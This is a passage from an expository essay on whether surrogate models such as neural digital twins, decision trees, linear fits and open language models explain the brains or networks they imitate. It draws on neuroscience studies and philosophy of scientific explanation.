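|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generic | 0.16 | 1.15 | 0.17 | 1.22 |
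| Constrained | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.28 |
| Constrained, without Dale's law | 0.18 | 0.86 | 0.18 | 2.21 |
| Constrained, with long-range inhibition | 0.20 | 0.54 | 0.18 | 1.19 |
| Constrained, without spikes | 0.17 | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.46 |

The generic network fitted ordinary trials slightly better, so ranking the models by their predictions on those trials would have favored it, but it failed badly on trials with light. When the researchers silenced area B, the generic network's area A became active in every trial. In the true circuits, the proportion of active trials stayed the same or fell by 3 percentage points. The generic network's average error in predicting this change was 48.5 percentage points, compared with 7 for the constrained network. The individual distances with light are uncertain (1.15 ± 1.07, for example), but the average difference between the two kinds of network is highly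 significant.

The way light silences an area suggests why Dale's law and local inhibition mattered most. The simulated light activates B's inhibitory neurons, which silence the rest of B. In the generic network, the model neurons that represent these cells may excite other neurons, including some in area A. This error may not affect ordinary trials, because the two areas are active together and other weights can compensate, but it matters when the light drives those neurons on their own.

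Sourmpis and colleagues found the same reversal in recordings from mice. The generic network again fitted ordinary trials better, while the constrained one better predicted the effects of light. Knowledge of how cortical neurons connect had improved the model, but the usual score didn't reflect this. Spiking neurons also made the model more realistic but mattered much less, so adding biological detail doesn't automatically help.

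A model that passes such tests could guide finer interventions. In a simulated mouse, Sourmpis and colleagues used the fitted network's gradients to find a few neurons that strongly influence movement, then changed the movement by briefly stimulating them. They haven't yet tried this in a real animal.

### Starting from the wiring

Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024), in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, built their model from the measured connections among 64 types of cell in the fruit fly's motion pathways. The wiring diagram didn't include the properties of individual neurons or the strengths of their synapses, so the researchers left these as unknowns. They then trained the network to detect motion in video, without fitting it to neural responses.

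The trained network's activity agreed with measurements from 26 earlier experimental studies. Each model neuron corresponds to a known type of cell in the fly, so experimenters can check the model's predictions about any of them. That is much harder with the core of the mouse twin, whose units don't correspond to particular neurons.

The wiring diagram and the assumption that the circuit detects motion made up for the missing recordings. That assumption was safe because biologists had studied these cells for decades, but assuming a circuit's function would be a guess for many other parts of a brain. The agreement with earlier studies is still good evidence, since the researchers didn't use measurements from those studies in training. Lappalainen and colleagues also found that wiring is a more useful constraint when each neuron connects to few others, as is typical in brains.

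Seung's *Predicting visual function by interpreting a neuronal wiring diagram* (2024) also used no training. He inferred from the connections of six cell types in the fly's visual system that these cells respond to the orientation of edges, and offered this as a prediction for experiments to test.

Such predictions need testing because the same wiring can support different conclusions. *The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome* notes that short chains of connections link almost any two neurons in the fly's brain, which could mean that signals spread widely. But the paper's linear model of the same wiring suggests that activity stays within small, largely independent groups of neurons. A wiring diagram rules out many mechanisms, but it doesn't specify how strongly a connection acts in a living brain, so only experiments that disturb the neurons can show how far signals travel.

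### Smaller models and descriptions in words

Even an accurate model of a neuron may be too complicated to understand. In *Compact deep neural network models of visual cortex*, Cowley, Stan and colleagues (2023) trained a large ensemble of networks to predict the responses of V4 neurons in monkeys, then compressed it into small models with similar accuracy and about 5,000 times fewer parameters. They tested the small models by using them to synthesise images and showing these to the monkeys.

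The small models had similar filters in their early stages and differed mainly in how they combined the filters' outputs. For neurons that respond to dots, the researchers could follow the whole calculation and describe it as a few simple steps that V4 neurons could perform. Compressing the models made these steps visible, and the new recordings confirmed that the real neurons had the same preferences as the models. Neither showed that the cells feeding a real V4 neuron perform the same steps, because the recordings measured only that neuron's response.

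*Letting the neural code speak* replaces each neuron's twin with a short written description. The researchers ran 1.2 million photographs through twins of 438 neurons in V1 and 205 in V4. For each neuron, a language model read captions of the 15 photographs with the highest predicted responses and described what the photographs had in common. For example, one V4 neuron seemed to respond most to glossy, eye-like shapes. An image generator then produced new pictures from each description, and the researchers adjusted their position, size and angle to suit the neuron.

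For 96.1 per cent of the V4 neurons, the best of these pictures had a higher predicted response than 95 per cent of natural images. Random pictures adjusted in the same way achieved this for only 8.8 per cent of neurons. The method also rediscovered V1 neurons' preference for oriented edges, although nobody had given the language model this information. It was less successful at describing what suppresses V1 neurons, perhaps because fine stripes and angles are hard to specify in words.

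All these responses came from the twins. The researchers haven't yet shown the pictures to monkeys, so the results establish that the descriptions fit the twins. They also kept only neurons that the twins predicted well, which excluded 48 per cent of those recorded in V4. The captioning model, the image generator and the V4 twin had all learned from similar photographs, and may share the same biases. The comparison with random pictures shows that the descriptions contain real information about each twin neuron, but it can't rule out an error that the twin itself makes. (Marin-Llobet, Hakim and colleagues (2026), in *Can neurons speak?*, work in the opposite direction, decoding a mouse's neural activity into a description of what it is watching.)

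Mehta, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable weight-space programming builds transparent transformers and brain encoding models*, try to make the encoding model readable from the start instead of first building a digital twin. An AI agent writes a program that computes image features without any trained weights. Ridge regression then fits those features to brain scans, and the agent revises the program to improve the prediction score. Most of the improvement came in the first nine of 600 rounds, when the agent reproduced a classic model of V1 built from oriented filters. The agent later added measures of curvature, surface shape and colour contrast, among others, and the final program had 14 kinds of computation.

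On a second set of brain scans, which the agent hadn't used, the program's predictions had a correlation of 0.317 in higher visual areas. The best of seven older interpretable models reached 0.256, and all seven combined reached 0.283. To test whether a short description captured the program, the researchers gave new sessions of a language model a 185-word summary and had them write programs from it. These scored 0.451 on the original dataset, compared with 0.488 for the original program.

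A person can therefore state what this model computes, which is hardly possible for an ordinary deep network. But the agent chose the features for their prediction score, and the regression combined 9,996 of them, just under the limit of 10,000. The mixture that predicts a particular voxel may not be readable, even if each feature is. A readable calculation also need not be the one the brain performs. The clearest benefit so far may be in finding mistakes. When Mehta and colleagues applied the method to scans of people listening to stories, the readable features helped them identify a confound in the data.

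## What a model must do to explain

Mehta and colleagues' agent wrote a program that a person can read and that predicts brain scans fairly well, but nobody knows whether the brain performs the same calculations. By premise 3, the program explains how the brain responds only if the brain does perform them. Many philosophers of science would dispute that premise. They have variously held that an explanation must show that an event was to be expected, show what would have happened if things had been different, describe the right parts, or give somebody understanding. A surrogate can meet one of these requirements without meeting the others.

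### Explanation as prediction

Modern discussion of explanation begins with the deductive-nomological model, which Carl Hempel stated most influentially, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation*. On this account, we explain an event by deducing it from general laws and the particular circumstances. For example, we can deduce that a rod grew longer from the facts that it is copper, that someone heated it, and that copper expands when heated. Hempel held that a prediction has the same logical form, but we make the deduction before the event instead of after it. He also allowed a version of the model that uses statistical regularities instead of strict laws.

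If Hempel was right, premise 3 is doubtful. Chirimuuta (2020), in *Prediction versus understanding in computationally enhanced neuroscience*, points out that Hempel's view would tempt us to declare the coding problem in the primary visual and motor cortex solved, because deep networks already contain functions that accurately relate stimuli or movements to neural responses there. She objects that such functions show what to expect but not why.

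Two standard counterexamples support her. When the sun is 45 degrees above the horizon, a 10-metre flagpole casts a 10-metre shadow. We can deduce the shadow's length from the pole's height and the sun's angle, and this seems to explain the length. We can also deduce the pole's height from the shadow and the angle, but the shadow doesn't explain the height. In the second example, a falling barometer reading reliably precedes a storm. We can predict the storm from the reading, but the reading doesn't explain it, because a drop in air pressure causes both. Hempel's theory can't exclude these cases because, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of Explanation* puts it, the theory deals only in logical form. It requires no physical connection between the explanation and the event.

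Income could be such a barometer in the bank's case, if the network really uses postcodes.

The phrase "explained variance" makes this mistake easier. Thompson (2021) notes in *Forms of explanation and understanding for neuroscience and artificial intelligence* that the statistical term means only that one variable predicts another. Her example is a public contest called "Explaining the Human Visual Brain", which ranked models by how well they predicted brain activity.

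### What-if questions

James Woodward's account handles both counterexamples. As Thompson summarises it, explaining a phenomenon means showing what it depends on, so that we can tell how it would change if we intervened. A taller pole would cast a longer shadow, but lengthening the shadow by waiting until evening wouldn't make the pole grow. Pushing the barometer's needle down by hand wouldn't bring a storm.

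Some of these what-if questions concern the inputs, such as whether the bank's network would have accepted an applicant if she had earned more. The analyst can change the applicant's income, keep everything else the same, including the postcode, and read off the decision tree's answer. But this produces a rich applicant from a poor district, one of the rare cases on which the tree and a network that uses postcodes disagree. A high score on ordinary applicants is therefore weak evidence that the surrogate answers even these questions correctly. The surrogate has to match the network on the inputs that the intervention would create, which are often out of distribution.

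Chirimuuta grants that networks that predict responses to new stimuli meet one of Woodward's conditions for explanation, because they show how a neuron would have responded to a different image. She leaves open whether that is enough. On a stricter reading of Woodward, an explanation must state how the response depends on the image, and a trained network represents that dependency only implicitly, in its weights.

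Other what-if questions concern the network's parts. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes how researchers alter a mechanism piece by piece to learn what each part contributes. A linear regression often has nothing that corresponds to the altered part. A surrogate with more structure may have a corresponding part and still wrongly predict the effect of altering it. The series and parallel filters, for example, respond identically to every input until someone silences one of them. On Woodward's account, then, a good surrogate can explain how responses depend on stimuli without explaining how they depend on the circuit.

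### Parts that correspond

Kaplan and Craver's (2011) model-to-mechanism mapping requirement, or 3M, is the closest thing in the literature to premise 3. *Explanatory models in neuroscience* (Cao and Yamins, 2021) quotes its two conditions. First, the variables in the model must correspond to identifiable components, activities and organisational features of the mechanism that produces the phenomenon. Second, the mathematical dependencies among those variables must correspond to causal relations among the components.

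A model that only relates inputs to outputs describes a phenomenon without explaining it. *Large Language Models as Modal Models in Linguistics* (2026), following Craver, calls this a phenomenal model. According to *Mechanism Plausibility in Generative Agent-Based Modeling* (2026), a simulation becomes more than that when its builders state which of its parts represent which parts of the mechanism. This mapping is a hypothesis, and a match between the simulation's outputs and the real system's barely tests it.

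Philosophers disagree about how strictly to apply 3M. Hodgkin and Huxley modelled the nerve impulse by fitting equations to voltage changes in the squid's giant axon. Craver argued that their model was not fully mechanistic, because terms such as "activation" stood in for parts not yet found. Levy replied that biologists routinely and deliberately leave out such detail. But Cao and Yamins report that both sides accept the model as mechanistic once its variables are taken to stand for subunits of ion channels. This interpretation changes what the terms refer to but leaves the equations the same.

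Cao and Yamins agree with Levy and propose a revised requirement, 3M++, with two additions. One is that the model must be runnable, meaning that it takes the same kind of input as the target, including new instances, and produces the behaviour in question. A diagram with one box per brain area does not meet this requirement because it cannot take a photograph as input. The model should include only as much detail as it needs to run.

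The other addition is a rule for matching the model's parts to the target's. No two monkeys have the same neurons, so researchers who compare monkeys already need a rule for translating between them. In later visual areas, they usually treat each neuron in one animal as a weighted sum of neurons in the other. Cao and Yamins require the same kind of translation between the model and a monkey, and they expect the model to predict a monkey's neurons only as well as another monkey's neurons do.

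These conditions exclude some very good predictors. A network with a single enormous hidden layer can approximate anything a deep network computes, but it has no sequence of stages to match to a sequence of brain areas. Cao and Yamins also reject a seven-layer network that other researchers had fitted to a detailed simulation of a pyramidal cell, a common type of neuron in the cortex. The network predicted held-out responses well, but its layers didn't correspond to seven subsystems of the cell, nor its units to molecules or groups of molecules. Because the target was a simulation, its mechanism was fully known, and a surrogate fitted only to its inputs and outputs had not recovered that mechanism.

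### Do deep networks explain vision?

Cao and Yamins accept some deep convolutional networks as mechanistic models of the ventral visual pathway, the series of areas that primates use to recognise objects. Researchers trained these networks to name objects in photographs, then fitted a linear readout to neural recordings. Late layers best predicted the inferior temporal cortex, at the end of the pathway, while middle layers best predicted V4 and early layers best matched V1. In the inferior temporal cortex, predictions correlated with responses at about 0.7, while the correlation between two monkeys' responses was about 0.8 in unpublished data.

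The order of the layers is the most persuasive part of this evidence because nobody trained the networks to have it. A digital twin that learned its features from neural responses needs separate evidence of this kind. Bertram and colleagues looked for such evidence in the mouse twin, but its early layers resembled the retina only weakly.

The linear translation is the weak point. When Han and colleagues tested it on known networks, a linear readout sometimes gave the wrong architecture the best score. Cao and Yamins acknowledge that linear translation is too loose for V1, because a model made of weighted mixtures of oriented filters may contain no oriented filter. They would use the strictest translation that works between animals, but when they wrote, nobody had recorded enough neurons to identify it.

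In *Deep convolutional neural networks are not mechanistic explanations of object recognition*, Grujičić criticizes another part of the evidence, which comes from representational similarity analysis. This common method compares a network with a brain without fitting a readout. Like CKA, it checks whether the same pairs of images produce similar responses in both. Researchers must first choose a measure of difference between responses, and their choice can change which images count as similar. Suppose three units respond to an orange with (1, 2, 3), to a pear with (2, 4, 6) and to a chair with (3, 2, 1). Measured by correlation, the orange and the pear are identical, because their responses rise in proportion, while the orange and the chair are as different as possible. Measured by straight-line distance, the orange is closer to the chair (2.83) than to the pear (3.74).

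Unlike correlation, straight-line distance takes the overall strength of the response into account. The right measure depends on whether the neurons that receive these signals use that strength. Grujičić says researchers rarely check this for object recognition, although their conclusions can depend on it. In a study of the brain's face area, correlation favoured the hypothesis that each neuron prefers one view of a face. Straight-line distance couldn't distinguish that hypothesis from the rival hypothesis that neurons respond alike to mirror-image views.

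Even if researchers agreed on a measure, it wouldn't show that a network and a brain use the same features. People recognise objects mainly by shape, but many of these networks rely on texture. If objects with similar textures also tend to have similar shapes, the network and the brain will produce similar patterns of differences between objects even though they use different features.

Grujičić concludes that the networks show neither how the brain recognises objects nor even how it might, because they don't narrow down the possible mechanisms. But her argument shows only that one kind of comparison can't pick out the mechanism, which is less than her title claims. Other evidence might still pick it out, and she calls direct interventions on neurons the gold standard. She also suggests an easier test, checking whether networks that a measure rates as similar also make similar mistakes.

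In *Do DNNs explain the visual system?*, Colaço, Poldrack and colleagues decline to answer the title question. They think it is ill-posed until someone specifies what counts as explaining, which phenomenon is at issue, which features of the model supposedly match the brain, how much the model explains, and who has to understand it. Craver is one of the group, but it does not simply apply his 3M criterion. No one thinks that a layer has as many units as a brain area has neurons, so a mismatch there is no objection. But some people do claim that successive layers correspond to successive brain areas, and that claim could be false. Sexton and Love tested it by feeding recorded brain activity into a network. Even activity from early visual areas supported the network's performance only when they fed it into a late layer.

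Colaço and colleagues add that predictive success alone doesn't show that a network explains, and that an incomplete model can still explain. For example, a model might capture the order of processing stages but not what happens at each one. This is compatible with premise 3 but makes it a matter of degree, since a surrogate can be right about some parts of a mechanism and wrong about the rest.

### Understanding

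On the accounts so far, a model could explain a brain even if nobody understood the model. Chirimuuta starts from understanding instead. She uses a test from the philosopher Henk de Regt, who counts a theory as intelligible if scientists can recognise its characteristic consequences without exact calculation.

Her main example is software that turns activity in the motor cortex into movements of a cursor or robotic arm. An early method, the population vector, adds up the neurons' preferred directions, each weighted by the neuron's firing rate. If a neuron that prefers "down" fires 20 times a second and one that prefers "left" fires 5 times, the predicted movement is about 14 degrees left of straight down. Anyone can see that the movement would turn further left if the second neuron fired faster. The method assumes that preferred directions are evenly spread, which is false, but researchers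 used it for nearly three decades. Recurrent networks now control the cursor better, but their builders can't say in advance how a change in firing will affect the movement.

Chirimuuta argues that this is a lasting trade-off. Simple models are intelligible because they are nearly linear, make explicit assumptions, suggest a picture of the circuit, and state the function they compute. Networks predict better because they approximate a much more complicated function. Even if someone wrote that function out in full, the equation would be too long to grasp. (Her claim covers networks that researchers use to learn a function, not those meant to resemble the brain's anatomy.)

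She infers that understanding doesn't require a true model. Her challenge to premise 3 is more radical than Hempel's, because she thinks a simple model can give understanding partly because it is wrong about the target.

Crook and Kästner, in *Don't Fear the Bogeyman*, reply that she confuses understanding a model with using it to understand a phenomenon. They imagine a quantity that depends on five factors. Bob's model adds up two of them, and he understands it perfectly. Alice's model weights all five, but she always forgets the fifth. For example, suppose the true weights are 0.8, 0.9, 0.7, 0.2 and 0.5, and every factor equals 10. The right answer is 31. Bob predicts 20 and Alice predicts 26. Crook and Kästner conclude that Alice understands the phenomenon better than Bob does, although she understands her model less well than he understands his.

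The example counts against the idea that a model must be simple to explain. It is a weaker defence of opaque networks, because Alice knows four of her five weights and what each one multiplies, whereas the user of a trained network may know nothing comparable. Crook and Kästner recognise this and rely on later analysis to show how the network works. Such analysis sometimes succeeds. For example, Cowley and colleagues compressed their models of V4 until they could follow the whole calculation for some neurons. Crook and Kästner also treat better prediction as one sign of better understanding, which is one of the claims Chirimuuta disputes.

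A study of working memory gives them a stronger case. Kozachkov and colleagues trained recurrent networks with and without synapses that change briefly with use. Both kinds could hold information despite distractions, but the networks with changeable synapses were more robust to losing connections, and their activity was closer to that of the prefrontal cortex. The researchers learned what one part contributes by adding and removing it, without interpreting the rest of the network.

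A person can also understand a model completely without knowing how it relates to its target. Sullivan, cited by Crook and Kästner, calls this problem "link uncertainty". In *Understanding with Toy Surrogate Models in Machine Learning*, Páez summarises Sullivan's view that an opaque model can provide understanding if adequate scientific evidence connects it to the phenomenon. The analyst's decision tree, by contrast, is completely transparent, but her evidence connects it only to the network's answers, not to how the network reaches them. She would need separate evidence about borrowers to know whether those answers reflect who really repays loans.

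Páez nevertheless defends surrogates like hers, even when they sacrifice some accuracy. In one of his examples, researchers extracted a decision tree from a random forest, a model that combines many such trees, to predict diabetes. The extracted tree was less accurate than the forest but simple enough for people to pick out high-risk groups and work out how a different patient would fare. Páez considers understanding to be this kind of ability. In his view, a surrogate provides it if it approximates the original reasonably well and tests show that users can reason with it. Researchers often skip those tests. A survey of 117 papers that evaluated one popular kind of explanation found that only 36 included any tests with users.

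Páez points out that many different trees can be equally accurate, so no single tree can be the correct account of the forest, and he doesn't claim that the tree describes the forest's mechanism. This also limits what a user can safely do with a single tree. Suppose the analyst fits a second tree that tests postcodes first and also matches 97 per cent of decisions. The two trees would give a rich applicant from a poor district opposite advice. Páez's defence is most convincing for questions on which all the equally good surrogates agree, and an analyst can identify these questions by fitting several surrogates.

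### Five hard cases

The accounts come apart most clearly when a model does very well on one of them and badly on another:

| Model and target | Predicts well? | What-if questions about inputs? | What-if questions about parts? | Corresponding parts? | Can a person grasp it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete lookup table of a network | Perfectly | All | None | No | No |
| Exact copy of a network | Perfectly | All | All | Yes | No better than the original |
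| Epicycles, for the planets | Well | Dates only | No | No | Yes |
| Merge sort, for an insertion-sort program | Perfectly | All | No | No | Yes |
| Transformer trained on orbits, for the planets | Very well | For similar orbits | No sign of it | No sign of them | No |

A complete lookup table lists a network's output for every possible input. For black-and-white images of 28 by 28 pixels, it would need 2⁷⁸⁴ rows, or about 10²³⁶, so nobody could ever build one, but no surrogate could have higher prediction fidelity. De Regt and Dieks, whom Chirimuuta cites, deny that such an oracle would be a scientific theory, because we couldn't grasp how it generated its predictions. It also wouldn't explain the network's behaviour well. To discover that the network ignores the corners of the image, someone would have to compare a great many rows to find that the corners never change the output. The statement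 that the network ignores the corners would explain something that the table does not, even though the table contains the same facts.

An exact copy has the opposite fault. It satisfies 3M as fully as any model could, but it is no easier to understand than the original, as Chirimuuta says of a model that reproduced the brain. Páez adds that putting back everything a simple surrogate leaves out gives us the object we wanted to explain. Some philosophers would reply that explaining and understanding are separate. Thompson argues that a true explanation sent by aliens would still be true if no human could follow it. Even on that view, a copy doesn't show which of its parts matter for a given behaviour. It is very well suited to experiments, though, and these might lead to an explanation.

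Epicycles belong to Ptolemy's astronomy, in which a planet moves on a small circle whose centre moves on a larger circle around a stationary Earth. To see why they predict so well, suppose that Earth and Mars both circle the sun, at distances of 1 and 1.52. If their positions at time t are e(t) and m(t), we see Mars in the direction of

m(t) − e(t)

In a simplified Ptolemaic model, the large circle contributes m(t) and the small one contributes −e(t), so the sum is the same. The two models agree on where Mars will appear on every date, including the weeks when it seems to move backwards. The small circle has the size and period of Earth's orbit, but the model assigns that motion to Mars. It would therefore wrongly predict how Mars would look from a planet that stood still. Epicycles also count against treating intelligibility as enough for explanation, since astronomers understood this model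 thoroughly and were still mistaken about the planets.

Insertion sort puts a list in order by taking the items one at a time and placing each among those already sorted. Merge sort splits the list in half, sorts each half in the same way, and merges the results. They give the same output for every list of numbers, so each is a perfect surrogate of the other. Either one explains why 2 comes before 7 in the output, because both put smaller numbers first, but not how long the other takes. For 1,000 numbers in random order, insertion sort makes about 250,000 comparisons and merge sort fewer than 9,000. Doubling the length of the list roughly quadruples the number of comparisons for insertion sort and slightly more than doubles it for merge sort. Someone who timed the programs could tell them apart, so whether two systems behave identically depends on what we measure.

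*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) trained a transformer to predict the positions of planets and then tested whether it had learned Newtonian mechanics. In Newton's theory, the planets' future motion depends on their masses, relative positions and relative velocities, so a network that had learned the theory should rely on those quantities when it extrapolates. The transformer predicted orbits accurately but showed little tendency to rely on them. The paper compares the transformer to Kepler's laws, which describe the shape of the orbits very precisely but apply only to orbits and don't explain why planets follow them.

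Despite this failure, a network trained on prediction can find the law under other conditions. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) traced part of the failure to how the original experiment represented space. The network received each position as one of many separate bins, so neighbouring points looked as unrelated as distant ones. After the researchers changed this and made the predictions more stable, the network learned a Keplerian model, based on the shape of the whole orbit, when it was given a long history, and a Newtonian model, based on forces, when it was given a short one. As with the hints in the simulated zebrafish, the assumptions researchers built in determined which of several good predictors the training found.

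### Behaviour, production and origin

Much of the disagreement disappears once we specify what we want to explain. The behaviour of the bank's network is its pattern of decisions, including whom it refuses and what would have changed its answer. The neuroscientist David Marr called this the computational level and distinguished it from the algorithm that carries out the computation and the hardware that runs it. Páez places simple surrogates entirely at the computational level. A surrogate can explain behaviour in this sense if it stays accurate when someone changes one input at a time and if a person can use it. It doesn't need to have the mechanism right, so Premise 3 is too strong for explanations of behaviour.

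Premise 3 does hold, however, for explanations of how the network produces its decisions. Hempel's account can't support an exception, because the flagpole and barometer examples show that a sound prediction may have nothing to do with how an event comes about. Chirimuuta's account can't either, because an intelligible but false model of the steps leaves us mistaken about them. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) sets a demanding version of the requirement for AI networks. It requires an algorithm that approximates the network's behaviour and tracks its internal computation, and an account of where in the network each step takes place. A match between outputs is evidence only about whether the algorithm approximates the behaviour.

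How much detail about the mechanism an explanation needs still depends on the question. A merge sort written in one programming language explains how a merge sort in another puts a list in order, but not why the second program uses twice as much memory. Cao and Yamins are right to relax 3M in this sense.

A complete account of the mechanism would still not show why the network has it. Perhaps the network relies on postcodes because half of the old application forms left out the applicant's income. Neither the finished network's wiring nor a surrogate of it would show that the forms were incomplete. The explanation lies in the training data and in what the training rewarded. *On the role of theory and modeling in neuroscience* (2020) calls models that address such questions normative, because they start from a system's goals and constraints. The vision networks may be more useful for this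 purpose than for describing circuits. They were trained only to name objects, and their middle layers came to resemble V4, which suggests that V4 responds as it does partly because object recognition calls for it. A digital twin fitted to V4's responses could predict them better without offering such a reason, because it would be fitted to match those responses whatever their purpose.

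## Surrogates of an AI network's whole behaviour

Premise 4 extends the argument from brains to trained AI networks. The surrogates most like encoding models are those fitted only to a network's inputs and outputs. If a surrogate matches a network well but doesn't show how the network works, researchers can't blame noise or a shortage of data, as they could with neurons.

### Fitting a tree or a line to a network's answers

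A global surrogate imitates a network across all the inputs of interest. The simplest way to make one is to collect inputs, record the network's outputs, fit a readable model to those outputs, and measure how closely the model and the network agree on inputs held back from the fitting. This procedure does not use the true answers. The bank's analyst made her decision tree this way.

Craven and Shavlik, in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, introduced a more sophisticated method called TREPAN in the mid-1990s. An ordinary tree-growing program divides its data at every split, so it has few examples left for the lower branches. TREPAN generates new examples and uses the network to label them:

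1. The network classifies all of its own training examples.
2. TREPAN chooses which leaf of the tree to split next. It multiplies the share of examples that reach each leaf by the share of those on which the tree and the network disagree. A leaf with 40 per cent of applicants and 10 per cent disagreement gets 0.04, so it comes before a leaf with 5 per cent of applicants and 50 per cent disagreement, which gets 0.025.
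3. It collects at least 1,000 examples for that leaf, generating any that are missing. These must satisfy the conditions on the path to the leaf, but their other features take random values, drawn according to how common each value is in the training data.
4. It chooses the question that best separates the network's different answers. This can be a compound question, such as whether an applicant meets at least two of three conditions.
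5. It stops splitting a leaf when nearly all the examples there get the same answer, and stops growing the tree at a set size, which was 15 questions in these experiments.

Craven and Shavlik defined fidelity as the percentage of test examples that the tree and the network classify the same way. Fidelity ranged from 85.7 to 95.9 per cent across four tasks, which included diagnosing heart disease and predicting politicians' parties from their votes.

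TREPAN draws each feature separately, so it would generate rich applicants from poor districts far more often than a bank sees them. If the bank's analyst had included postcode as an input, these artificial applicants could have shown her whether the network's decisions followed income or postcode. But the fidelity scores come from ordinary test examples, so they hardly reflect how well a tree matches the network on such applicants.

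A local surrogate imitates the network only near one input. An analyst can apply LIME, a widely used method from 2016, to a single refused applicant. The analyst creates many random variants of the applicant's details, records the network's output for each, and fits a linear model that gives more weight to the variants closest to the original. The coefficients estimate how much each detail matters for applicants like this one. The analyst can score the fit with R², weighted in the same way.

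For example, suppose a network computes x². The best-fitting line has a slope of about 2 near x = 1 and about 6 near x = 3. Each line is accurate close to the point where it was fitted, but the second predicts 51 at x = 10, where the network gives 100. A local surrogate can therefore support the what-if reasoning that Páez values, but only for small changes to the input.

Premise 1 applies to both kinds of surrogate. Vidal and Ferry (2026) point out in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* that many prediction tasks have several models that are almost equally accurate but rely on different features. The same can be true when the task is to predict a network's answers.

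### What a high-fidelity surrogate can miss

Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, measures how well a straight-line model can imitate a network. The linearity score is the R² of the best linear surrogate, with the network's outputs in place of the true outcomes:

λ = 1 − (sum of squared differences between network and line) / (sum of squared differences between network and its own average)

Suppose again that the network computes x², and that we test it on four inputs. The best line is 3x − 1:

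| Input | Network | Best line | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| 3 | 9 | 8 | 1 |

The squared differences add up to 4. The network's average output is 3.5, and the squared differences from that average add up to 49, so λ = 1 − 4/49 = 0.92. With the inputs −3, −1, 1 and 3, the outputs are 9, 1, 1 and 9, so the best line is flat and λ is 0. As with the line fitted to the arctangent, the score depends on the inputs as well as the network.

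Suppose the true outcomes in the table are also exactly x². The network then predicts them perfectly, while a line fitted to them is the same as the surrogate and has an R² of 0.92. The network's whole advantage over a linear model therefore lies in the 8 per cent of variance that the surrogate leaves out, so nobody could learn from the surrogate why the network does better.

Eshbaugh found something similar in data on medical insurance costs. A neural network predicted the costs with an R² of 0.87, compared with 0.78 for an ordinary linear model. A linear surrogate of the network had a fidelity of 0.92, but its R² on the actual costs was only 0.67.

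Part of this result follows from the method. Ordinary linear regression finds the line that best fits the costs, so a line fitted to the network's outputs on the same data can't fit them better. The size of the gap is more surprising. If all the scores came from exact fits to the same data, most of the network's own error would have to be a linear function of the inputs, and the surrogate would have reproduced that error.

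Tree surrogates kept more of the network's advantage in accuracy than linear ones did. On the heart-disease data, Craven and Shavlik's network was right 84.5 per cent of the time, TREPAN's tree 81.8 per cent, and a tree grown directly from the data 71.0 per cent. TREPAN's trees were also more accurate than directly grown ones on the other three tasks. Tree-growing programs, unlike linear regression, don't usually find the best possible model, so the extra examples labelled by the network can help them. A surrogate can therefore keep much of a network's advantage or lose all of it, and you can't tell which from the fidelity score alone.

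Eshbaugh also trained a network to predict Californian house prices, using only the middle 80 per cent of the income range. Fidelity was about 0.65 both in that range and in the richest tenth, which was excluded from training, but fell to 0.29 in the poorest tenth. The surrogate predicted prices less accurately than the network in the middle range, but more accurately in the richest tenth. These results count against using the surrogate to explain why the network predicts well or to judge where its predictions can be trusted, but not against using it to describe the network's outputs, which is all it was fitted to do.

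### One language model as a stand-in for another

Most people can use the leading language models only through an interface that returns text and, at best, the probabilities of a few likely words. Researchers who want to look inside a model therefore often study an open one instead and hope that their findings carry over. *Surrogate Fidelity* (Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, tested whether they do, using eleven models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families. These models were not fitted to one another, so they are surrogates only in a loose sense, like the vision networks that neuroscientists borrow as models of the brain.

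The main test was BoolQ, a set of passages with true-or-false questions about them. Chlenski and colleagues compared the models at several levels.

Prediction fidelity is the squared correlation, r², between two models' log-odds across 3,270 questions. A model's log-odds are the natural logarithm of its probability of "true" minus the natural logarithm of its probability of "false". For example, probabilities of 0.8 and 0.1 give log-odds of 2.08.

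At the attribution level, they deleted one sentence of the prompt at a time and measured how far the log-odds moved. If deleting a sentence changes the probabilities to 0.5 and 0.4, the log-odds fall from 2.08 to 0.22, so the sentence's effect is 1.86. Attribution fidelity is the r² between the effects measured in two models across some 27,500 deletions. Deleting a sentence is an intervention on the input, so this level tests whether one model can be used to predict how changing the input would affect another.

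The mechanistic level requires access to a model's internals. Deleting a sentence shifts the list of numbers in the model's last layer, and only the part of the shift along one particular direction, the readout direction, changes the log-odds:

effect = length of the shift × length of the readout direction × cosine of the angle between them

If the readout direction has length 1, a shift of length 2 at 60 degrees to it changes the log-odds by 1, while the same shift at 90 degrees doesn't change them. Chlenski and colleagues compared the lengths and the angles separately. They also compared attention, the weight a model gives to each part of the text when drawing information from it, and checked whether an open model's internals could predict the effects of deletions in another model.

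| Comparison on BoolQ | Models | Median r² |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions | All eleven | 0.72 |
| Effects of deleting a sentence | All eleven | 0.45 |
| Average attention | Open only | 0.90 |
| Length of the internal shift | Open only | 0.84 |
| Cosine of its angle with the readout direction | Open only | 0.20 |
| One model's average attention and another's effects | Open models predicting all | 0.002 |

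Models that gave similar answers often relied on different sentences. Across seven test settings, prediction fidelity was higher than attribution fidelity in 360 of 385 comparisons between models.

However, much of the agreement on predictions came simply from both models getting the answers right. Suppose two models have log-odds that average about 3 when the right answer is "true" and about −3 when it is "false", and that vary around those averages with a variance of 1. If the two models' variations are unrelated, their log-odds still have a correlation of 0.9 (r² = 0.81) across all questions, but the correlation is zero among questions with the same right answer.

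Chlenski and colleagues found a milder version of this pattern. For Llama 3-8B and GPT-4o, r² was 0.66 across all questions, but 0.42 for "true" questions and 0.35 for "false" ones when they analysed the two groups separately. Over all pairs of models, the median r² for predictions fell to 0.50 for "true" questions and 0.41 for "false" ones, while the medians for the effects of deletions stayed at about 0.43. When they kept only questions that both models got right, predictions agreed less than effects did. They are cautious about this last result because excluding every question on which either model leaned towards the wrong answer narrows the range of log-odds, which can by itself lower the correlation.

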